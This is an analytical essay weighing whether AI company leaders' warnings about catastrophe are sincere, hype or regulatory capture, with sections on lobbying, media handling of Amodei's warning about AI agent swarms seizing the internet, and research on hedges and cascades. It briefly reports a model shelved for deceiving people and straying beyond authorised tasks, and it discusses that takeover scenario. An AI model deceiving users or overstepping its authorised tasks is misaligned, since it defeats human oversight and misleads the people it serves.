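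Ideology is hard to tell from sincere alarm because ideologues are sincere too. The main difference is whether evidence changes a person's mind. Evidence seems to have changed Amodei's mind, at least on policy, since he asked for a slowdown only after the rapid progress and the incidents of 2026.

### Lobbying

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required precautions against catastrophes from developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. It was the first serious American attempt at binding rules, and Lovely notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it before the governor vetoed it. If OpenAI wanted to capture regulators, it should have supported the bill, which Ng and others expected to hurt developers of open models. Its opposition fits better with the theory that its warnings were hype, and is harder to reconcile with sincere alarm.

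OpenAI apparently still opposes some state rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused it of trying to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, Axios reports. He said technology companies have a long history of announcing one policy and paying lobbyists to fight for the opposite. Bores has a stake in the dispute because he sponsored an AI safety law himself. OpenAI says it is preparing safeguards that no government yet requires, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. It could also sincerely want one national rule instead of fifty state ones, although defeating the state rules while there is no national one would leave it bound by neither.

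Anthropic has been more supportive of binding rules. It asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it endorsed a milder California law. In his August post, Amodei supported an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Anthropic also funds a political nonprofit in Washington run by Brad Carson, a former congressman. Carson offered to keep the donations anonymous, as most donors to such groups prefer, but Amodei insisted on disclosing them.

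This doesn't settle whether Anthropic wants safety or an advantage, because a rule that applies to the most expensive models could serve either purpose. Supporting a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its rivals would be better evidence that it wants safety. Its promise to admit embedded evaluators before anyone else had to comes fairly close, but Altman made the same promise within hours.

### Costly acts

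A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company wouldn't make it, and private sacrifices are better evidence than public ones because they bring no publicity. The Information's profile describes several. In 2019, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, his safety team delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months, according to a former OpenAI leader. The team feared that GPT-3, which nobody had yet trained, might be AGI. The fear was wrong, but a team that was only pretending to be afraid would have had little reason to delay the investment in private.

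In 2025 Anthropic's researchers worried that its Claude 4 models might help people make biological weapons. The company built filters to catch dangerous conversations, but they were expensive to run and often blocked harmless ones. When the finance department complained that the filters were reducing profits, Amodei refused to remove them. His refusal is quite consistent with sincere alarm, but also with ordinary prudence, since a company that helped someone make such a weapon would not stay in business for long.

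Amodei angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the Defense Department use Claude for "all lawful uses". Some investors disliked the dispute, and a company trying to capture a government wouldn't normally start one. But the refusal concerned what the military may do with AI, so it shows that Amodei will lose business over a principle, not that he fears extinction. In *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026), an investor recalls Amodei getting worked up about AI safety over dinner in 2023, while Amodei was raising $750 million. That recollection is consistent with almost any theory of why he warns about AI.

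Other decisions count against Anthropic. Early in 2026 it withdrew a promise not to release a model unless it could guarantee adequate protection beforehand. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that promises binding only Anthropic made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It has also taken money from the governments of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, although Amodei has written about using AI to undermine autocracies. He told staff that it was difficult to run a business on a rule against ever benefiting bad people. He is probably right, but a promise that a company drops once keeping it hurts its business is poor evidence of the company's sincerity.

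OpenAI's best example came in late September 2026, when Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Cancelling a planned release puts OpenAI at a real disadvantage to its competitors, but customers also don't want a model that lies to them, and OpenAI released the model's successor in November.

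### Before a share sale

Anthropic filed its first paperwork for a share sale at the start of June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), and published the report that annoyed Newport later that month. Someone who believes the hype theory will see an obvious connection between the filing and the report, but around the same time other people were asking AI companies to say less about danger.

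The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) reports, citing Newport, that investors wanted the companies to tone down the fear. Its headline attributes the request to the companies' bankers, but the article is thin evidence about bankers. The Information has firmer evidence about investors, from a fund manager who had met with Anthropic and wished that Amodei would "stop scaring everyone". PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* reports that the investor Gavin Baker publicly said Amodei should be "a more positive advocate for his own industry".

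Amodei mostly didn't oblige. When a director suggested a charm offensive about drug discovery, he rejected it because "the stakes here are more existential". In the August post, which Willison (2026) quotes at length, he argued that most people would find an advertisement about curing cancer deceptive, and that it would be better to actually cure it. Yet Anthropic did run a television commercial during the World Cup. It opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones, and urged viewers to ask "hard questions" about AI. Whatever Amodei feels, the company has evidently decided that its worries can be part of its brand.

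Warnings about jobs became milder. Amodei had predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, but by the summer he was saying that it would multiply what workers produce. Altman admitted that his team had been "pretty wrong" about office work. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) points out that both men's companies were expected to sell shares soon. That may be why they changed their tone, but they also had a good reason to revise their forecasts, because mass unemployment hadn't arrived.

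In September, Choe reports, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026 because it had work to do on safety and alignment. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) quotes him calling a sale "ill-advised". Anthropic went ahead with its sale and raised $81.3 billion in November. Altman's reason may be true, but he also had commercial reasons to wait, because AI shares had been falling and Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue.

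If a company warns loudly before a sale, supporters of the hype theory can call it advertising, and if it goes quiet, they can say the bankers have cleaned up its image. Because the theory fits both behaviors, neither is evidence for it. Testing it would first require establishing whether warnings raise or lower what investors pay, and investors disagree about that. Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some investors fear the talk of doom will backfire and lead the White House to take a stake in the company. The government had already restricted Anthropic's most advanced models that year, and in June Fortune (2026) reported an analyst's view that fighting Washington would damage the company's valuation.

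### The antitrust suit

The calls to slow down also exposed the companies to the new accusation that they were forming a cartel. On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his plan, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers treat the leaders' public support for a slower pace as an illegal agreement between competitors.

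A joint slowdown could save AI companies enormous sums on chips while customers kept paying for older models, so the companies have a selfish reason to want one, apart from capturing a regulator. American law forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, but the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need facts suggesting an actual agreement, not just that competitors behaved alike. Companies may also generally lobby the government together, even for rules that would benefit them.

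Amodei had publicly asked the government for a waiver so that companies could lawfully discuss safety standards, which someone arranging a secret cartel would be unlikely to do. The request fits sincere alarm and a wish for a legal cartel about equally well. Public support for slowing down can still hurt the companies, since it led to this suit within a week. The suit is also hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings are advertising, because the subscribers lose something only if the companies really do slow down, and critics who hold that view assume they won't.

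| What happened | Explanations it fits | Explanations it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and, according to Bores, state audit rules | Hype | Capture; sincere alarm, unless it objected only to state laws |
| Anthropic supports binding tests for the largest models | Sincere alarm, capture, ideology | Hype |
| Amodei's team delayed Microsoft's investment in 2019 | Sincere alarm, ideology | Hype, capture |
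| Anthropic kept its costly weapons filters | Sincere alarm, ideology, fear of liability | Hype, weakly |
| Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back risky models | Hype, ideology | Sincere alarm, unless it thinks acting alone is useless |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Sincere alarm, ordinary quality control | Hype, weakly |
| OpenAI postponed its share sale | Sincere alarm, hype, waiting for a better price | None clearly |
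| Both companies softened their warnings about jobs | Hype, an honest change of mind | None clearly |
| Amodei asked for a slowdown two months before selling shares | All four | None |

People argue most about the facts in the last three rows, but those facts barely help distinguish between the explanations. The more informative facts suggest that capture is a poor explanation of OpenAI's behaviour and that hype is a poor explanation of Amodei's. Capture could still explain Anthropic's behaviour, because its lobbying would look much the same whether or not capture was its aim.

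### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Diversion needs a separate test, because it is partly a claim about where other people's attention goes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from articles by its supporters and check each part. In their version it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, it lets AI companies frame the discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
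2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the real harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts people from that harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the philosophers ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They attribute both the investment and the fear to ChatGPT, which is convincing. They also note that investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. The analysts whom Axios interviewed in 2026 suggest one way fear might bring in money, but they were giving opinions about the market and hadn't measured anything.

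Executives are prominent in the debate too. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the extinction statement. They add that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates by playing dangers down, so executives' influence probably comes from money and power. The second reply is stronger, because a list of signers doesn't show whom ministers invite to meetings, and Sam Altman gets more of those invitations than most professors do.

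The philosophers found limited evidence that companies frame the discussion around future risks. They cite Google, which took its image generator offline in 2024 after it produced inaccurate and biased pictures, and a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive contracts to stop employees from warning regulators. This part of their paper has aged worst, since by September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were publicly asking for a slowdown because of mostly future dangers. The contracts were never strong evidence, because a company can stop its staff from talking about one risk while its chief executive gives speeches about another.

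As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophes. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. These are good American counterexamples, but Swoboda and colleagues don't consider the European case that Kayser-Bril describes, which is the critics' best example. The AI Act became law in 2024, after von der Leyen had repeated the extinction statement, but that doesn't prove she weakened the act because of the statement. Companies had plenty of other ways to lobby her.

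The second premise doesn't hold as a general rule. People can worry about two things at once, and funding one doesn't have to take money from the other. Swoboda and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased, though experiments on readers are a more direct test. They accept that some distraction is possible, because a regulator with a fixed budget may have to choose between cleaning biased data and studying how to control future systems, but they conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

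That is fair to the argument they reconstructed, but the critics need only a weaker one. The first premise lists four effects and is false if any is missing, but talk of extinction could distract people through just one. The philosophers also test whether the talk has diverted attention, while Gebru accuses people of trying to divert it, which they could do without succeeding. Part of Lennard's complaint also stands, since talking about 2030 may suit an executive even if his audience doesn't forget the present. One of the paper's main contributors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. This gives him an interest in the answer, though the paper states its reasons openly enough for readers to judge them.

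### Interests on every side

The people who reject the warnings have interests too. In July 2026 Zuckerberg complained that other labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and asked for more realism (Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). Less than a week earlier, *'Call us whatever the hell you want'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) had described Meta's new advertising campaign for optimism about AI. Marketing experts said the campaign appealed to nostalgia for early Facebook and left out the company's recent lawsuits. Andreessen's firm owns shares in AI companies that regulation might slow down. Ng says openly that he strongly favours open models. Researchers who study present harms make no money from selling AI, but they compete with safety researchers for grants and attention.

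If everyone with an interest in the matter had to keep quiet, hardly anyone who understands the subject could speak. Ng himself warns that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

Mixed motives are likely because people who think AI will be the most powerful technology in history are more likely than others both to start AI companies and to be frightened of AI. Once a company exists, that fear can help its business. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reports that Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it win large business customers. Ng describes how a person's warnings can escalate gradually, which needn't involve any lying. Someone gives a mild warning, enjoys the attention, gives a stronger one, and then feels obliged to stay consistent.

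In 2023 Andreessen applied an old distinction between Baptists and bootleggers to warnings about AI. Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers supported it because it drove customers to them. He cast the people sincerely worried about AI as Baptists and the executives as bootleggers. But one person can be both, and may not know which motive is behind his warnings. By late November investors had complained for months that Amodei frightened people, while *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. A company run purely for money or purely for safety would probably have kept at least one of these groups happy.

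Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, think motives are mostly beside the point. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It, they accept that some chief executives may be exploiting the danger and that others have been two-faced about it. But they reply that if talking about a danger is profitable, "that doesn't affect whether the danger is real", and the same is true if it is unprofitable. Logicians call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a claim is true by where it came from.

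Motives do matter when a listener has nothing to go on except the speaker's word. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She hears a warning from a researcher who would give it nine times in ten if the danger were real and three times in ten if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.3} \approx 0.14,$$

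or 14 per cent. Now suppose the speaker is a salesman who would give the warning nine times in ten either way. The 0.3 becomes 0.9, and the answer is 5 per cent, exactly where she started. His greed makes the warning worthless to her as evidence, but it gives her no reason to think AI any safer than she did before he spoke.

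## What do readers and voters hear?

Few people who hear a warning about AI have read the essay or prospectus it came from. They get it from a headline, a post or a politician, often without some of its hedges, and they compare it with dangers they already know.

### One sentence and its headlines

In a 61-word sentence in his September essay on slowing down, Amodei described his "worry" that "in 6–12 months" a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of" seizing the whole internet through a lasting botnet, with damage "potentially" reaching hundreds of billions of dollars. The damage would keep growing, he wrote, "if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails".

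A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that an attacker controls remotely. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article about Amodei's warning, gives some idea of their usual size. Ten years ago, a botnet called Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak, out of the billions connected to the internet.

Amodei's sentence contains most kinds of hedge. "Worry" makes the claim personal, "6–12 months" gives a range of dates, "could" and "potentially" make it a possibility, and "capable of" limits it to what the swarm would be able to do. Quoting the sentence alone also drops a condition, because "such a swarm" refers to the previous sentence, where Amodei imagined agents with greater abilities than OpenAI's and a similar level of misalignment.

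Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, broke the news for Axios in two sentences, writing that swarms of rogue agents "could take over the internet in as little as six months from now". He kept "could" but dropped Amodei's worry, the word "capable" and the later end of the range. He also wrote that Amodei "pulls no punches", an odd description of his careful sentence. The summary line of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* was almost identical to Berkowitz's, though the headline quoted a calmer remark about making wise use of the time.

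The Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) stayed closer to the original. It kept "could be capable" and the full six to 12 months, and left out only Amodei's expression of worry. It also said the danger would arise if the industry failed to slow down, a condition Amodei had implied.

Other outlets varied more. VentureBeat's *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) quoted the whole sentence but opened by saying that a swarm could seize computers across the internet "within half a year". The headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quoted the middle of the sentence intact. In Italy, the headline of Punto Informatico's *Dario Amodei* said that AI agents *will* control the internet.

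| Version | "My worry" | "Could" | "Capable of" | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6–12 months |
| AP | No | Yes | Yes | Six to 12 months |
| TechRadar, headline | No | Yes | Yes | 6–12 months |
| Berkowitz | No | Yes | No | "As little as six months" |
| CBS News, summary line | No | Yes | No | "As little as six months" |
| Franzen, opening | No | Yes | No | "Within half a year" |
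| Punto Informatico, headline | No | No | No | None |

Journalists mostly kept Amodei's "could", which is short and protects them as well as him. They nearly always left out that he said he was worried. They wrote that he "warned" or "cautioned", so readers knew whose view it was, but this lost the hedge in "worry", since people can worry about things they think unlikely.

The change of date probably matters most. "As little as six months" gives the near end of the range accurately but leaves out the far end. "Within half a year" turns Amodei's earliest date into his latest. If the internet is still working normally in mid-March 2027, a reader who remembers Franzen's opening will think Amodei was wrong, even though by his own words the period of danger has just begun.

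Later stories also made the warning milder. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) put the possible damage at billions of dollars, where Amodei had written hundreds of billions. *Así podría secuestrar internet un enjambre de agentes de IA* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), in the Argentine newspaper *La Nación*, made the attack sound more likely but less severe. The headline kept "could", but the summary placed the attack among the "most probable" scenarios of chaos and described it as one that would paralyse only part of the network.

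The vaguest part of the sentence is Amodei's own wording, so quoting him accurately wouldn't have cleared it up. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, written for Axios, Sabin (2026) restored the full range of dates and asked security specialists about the claim. Numa Dhamani of the company iVerify called a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that a swarm needs costly computing power, unlike an ordinary botnet. Others were more worried, including Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel, who thought that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. A reader could accept Madduluri's claim and reject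 Amodei's, but Amodei's hedges give no basis for doing so.

### Does caution in a press release reach the news?

Much of the exaggeration in health news is already in the press releases that journalists work from. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* cites research showing that news stories closely follow these releases, exaggerations included.

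Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether more careful press releases lead to more careful news. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases about health research, and the researchers randomly chose which to edit. For example, if a study had found only that wine drinkers get more cancer, they changed "wine increases cancer risk" to "wine may increase cancer risk". In some releases they also added a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices could refuse the changes. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories.

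Headlines matched the strength of the evidence in 56 per cent of cases when the researchers had tried to correct the press release's claims, and in 52 per cent when they hadn't. The difference was small partly because many of the other releases were already careful and press offices rejected some of the suggestions. When the researchers sorted the releases by their final wording, the figures were 60 per cent for careful releases and 32 per cent for the rest. This comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences between the releases may explain part of the gap. In the randomised comparison, 55 per cent of releases in each group attracted coverage, so caution doesn't seem to have put journalists off.

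Journalists will apparently print a "may" if they are given a short sentence that contains one. Amodei gave them 61 words under a title that contains no forecast, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so each newsroom wrote its own short version. He could have supplied a short version that included the range and the "could". However, the trial dealt with routine health studies, and editors may be less patient with caution when a famous man is talking about the end of the internet.

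### What do people make of a hedge?

Even when a hedge reaches readers, they may not understand it as the writer meant it. The United Nations' climate panel defines its probability words: "very likely" means a chance of more than 90 per cent, and "unlikely" means less than 33 per cent. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues had 223 volunteers read sentences from one of the panel's reports and estimate the intended probabilities. Their estimates often fell outside the official ranges, even when they had the definitions in front of them. In 2014 Budescu and a larger team found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. People took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, but their estimates were more accurate when the range was printed beside the word.

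If this carries over to AI, a scientist who calls extinction "very unlikely" will alarm readers more than he meant to, and one who calls it "very likely" will alarm them less. "Could" is even harder to interpret because nobody has defined it, so a reader can reasonably take Hawking's "could spell the end" to mean a 40 per cent chance.

Hedges also affect trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 without a hedge and 3.5 with the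 verbal hedge. With the range it was 4.3, and the difference from no hedge was too small to distinguish from chance.

Across the four experiments, the verbal hedge lowered trust in the number more than three times as much as the range did. The hedge lowered trust in the people behind the number only slightly, and the range barely affected it. Adding "estimated" before the figure preserved trust, but only because readers didn't notice any uncertainty. The researchers then put a range into a real article on the BBC News website and surveyed 1,531 readers. Those who saw the range thought the unemployment rate was less certain but trusted it no less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same when they tested COVID-19 figures on 10,519 people, except that a range slightly lowered trust in the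 number.

An earlier experiment found that hedges can raise trust. In 2008 the communication researcher Jakob Jensen gave 601 people news stories about cancer research. Readers trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when a story reported the study's limitations, and when the scientists who had done the work admitted them themselves. The results may differ because Jensen's hedges named particular weaknesses, while "could be somewhat higher or lower" gives no reason for the doubt. Reactions also vary from person to person. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, reports that in several studies 25 to 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of the opposite.

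Warnings about AI differ from these examples in two important ways. Somebody could in principle count every unemployed person in Britain, so a range shows how far the estimate may be from the real number. No such number exists yet for deaths caused by superintelligence, and a range such as "10 to 25 per cent" can make a guess look like a measurement. Readers of the BBC article also began by rating the official statisticians above 5 out of 7 for trustworthiness and competence, while many people will have less trust in a chief executive who is about to sell shares.

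The findings about probability words are more likely to apply to AI, because people disagree about what "likely" means whatever the subject. Someone who warns that AI "could" cause a catastrophe should therefore give a probability and a date, and explain why they are uncertain, as the scientists in Jensen's study did.

### Would you board the plane?

Probability estimates also cause trouble, because outsiders compare them with risks they know. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company still doesn't know how to make it safe.

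Some of that feeling comes from a confusion in the example. The head of safety is warning passengers about future aircraft, not the one they are sitting in. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate inspired the comparison, likewise called the risk from current AI models low. A passenger who understood the warning would stay in his seat but demand that Boeing stop work on the new plane.

A flight also lasts hours, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. If his 10 per cent is spread evenly over the 3,650 days of a decade, the risk for one day is

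$$1 - 0.90^{1/3650} \approx 0.000029,$$

or about 1 in 35,000. That sounds much better than one in ten, but commercial flights kill fewer than one passenger in a million. A day at Hubinger's rate would still be more than twenty times as dangerous as a flight, and nobody can choose to stay on the ground.

Defenders of the labs have two better objections. Boeing could base its figure on tests and crash records, whereas Hubinger's is a personal judgement, and people inside a lab may use "10 per cent" to mean that they are very unsure. But regulators wouldn't let an aircraft maker fly a new plane if it was very unsure whether the plane would crash. Hubinger also wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" in the danger, so people have reason to take his number literally.

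The other objection is that an airline passenger gives up little by taking a later flight, whereas delaying AI could delay large benefits. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade. Someone with a fatal illness might accept an operation with a 10 per cent chance of killing him. That is a fairer comparison for the sick, but AI would expose everyone else to the risk too. The aeroplane comparison fairly shows how much risk people tolerate from other industries, but it is a poor guide to how well anyone has measured the risk from AI.

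### Does talk of extinction make people forget present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* discusses a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The journal's editors and other critics of the warnings assume that the public has a limited capacity for worry.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024 to test whether warnings of existential risk draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and false information, or about AI's benefits, except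 for a control group that saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent.

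| How people rated immediate harms after existential headlines | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The drop of 0.42, which the critics would predict, narrowly missed significance. It didn't reappear in the third and largest study, where the difference was slightly positive. In every group of that study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact.

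This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't show what months of such headlines would do, because participants saw only five. They also rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about all of them, whereas a minister drafting one bill has to choose which risks to address. Kayser-Bril's complaint was about the European Commission, so no experiment on the public can settle it.

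Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge a weakness in their measure of "capability". Respondents judged how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, so someone who thinks AI will be able to kill everyone but never will do so could answer either way. Partly for this reason, the later studies separated likelihood from impact. Headlines about Amodei blurred the same distinction. Extinction was also much less familiar as a news story when the experiments took place, more than two years before the autumn of 2026.

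### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views by the end of that week. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's in 2024 and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026. Amodei's post announcing his essay passed 70 million views within three days, according to 字母榜.

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike complained that a company was neglecting safety, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon's claim was bound to spread further. Hubinger, a serving team leader, also publicly confirmed Coxon's account and added a number.

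Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for several countries to sign a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. The language was stronger than after earlier resignations, and it came from both American parties. But none of these proposals is law, and the Trump administration rejected a slower pace within days.

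Polls from the time show that the public was angry mainly about data centres. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64 per cent of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov each found that at least 71 per cent opposed a data centre in their own area, a larger share than opposed a nuclear plant. Opinion had turned in February and March, half a year before Coxon posted, so his warning can't have caused the change.

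Hostility to data centres probably helped Coxon's warning spread. When Hinton left Google in 2023, ChatGPT was a novelty and hardly anyone objected to data centres. By September 2026 the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had moved to pause or restrict them, and people who already disliked the industry had a reason to share bad news about it. But it would be a mistake to read polls showing this hostility as fear of extinction, because a voter can object to her electricity bill and still think Coxon is talking nonsense. To find out whether he changed anyone's mind about extinction, a pollster would need answers to the same question on it from before and after 8 September.

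### Why 110 million views prove nothing about the danger

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for the way belief in a danger can spread even if nobody learns anything new about it. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily it comes to mind. When someone mentions a danger publicly, it comes to mind more easily, so more people find it plausible and mention it too. Some repeat it because they assume that so many others must know something, and some because they don't want to look callous or foolish by disagreeing.

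Economists study a simpler version, the information cascade, in which people copy one another for sensible reasons. Suppose nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous, and the chances seem even. Each person in turn gets a private hint that is right two times in three, hears the opinions of everyone before him, and then announces his own. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows his own hint. If the first two people both say "dangerous", the third should agree even if his own hint points to "safe", because he has two hints against one. Everyone after him is in the same position, so the announcements contain no new information from the third person on.

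The crowd can easily be wrong. The first two hints are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, and if they differ, the next two people start again from an even balance. The chance that everyone ends up following a mistake is therefore

$$\frac{1/9}{1/9 + 4/9} = \frac{1}{5}.$$

If the same thousand people had written down their hints without listening to each other, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

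Social media numbers are weaker evidence than those announcements. Lichtenberg writes that "over 100 million accounts on X" showed the public was ready for this debate, but the figure counts views, and one account can view a post several times. People also view posts they think are ridiculous.

In September, some people evidently had information of their own. Hubinger and Samuel Marks had worked on AI safety for years before Coxon posted, and they were reporting what they and their colleagues already believed. Each reply in what Mowshowitz called a preference cascade is therefore new evidence about opinion inside the labs. A senator who called the risk scary two days later was mostly reacting to those replies, so treating his alarm as additional evidence counts the same evidence twice.

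Coxon's huge audience is no reason to doubt his warning, because true warnings can spread the same way. Sharma's small audience also doesn't show that the world was safe in February.
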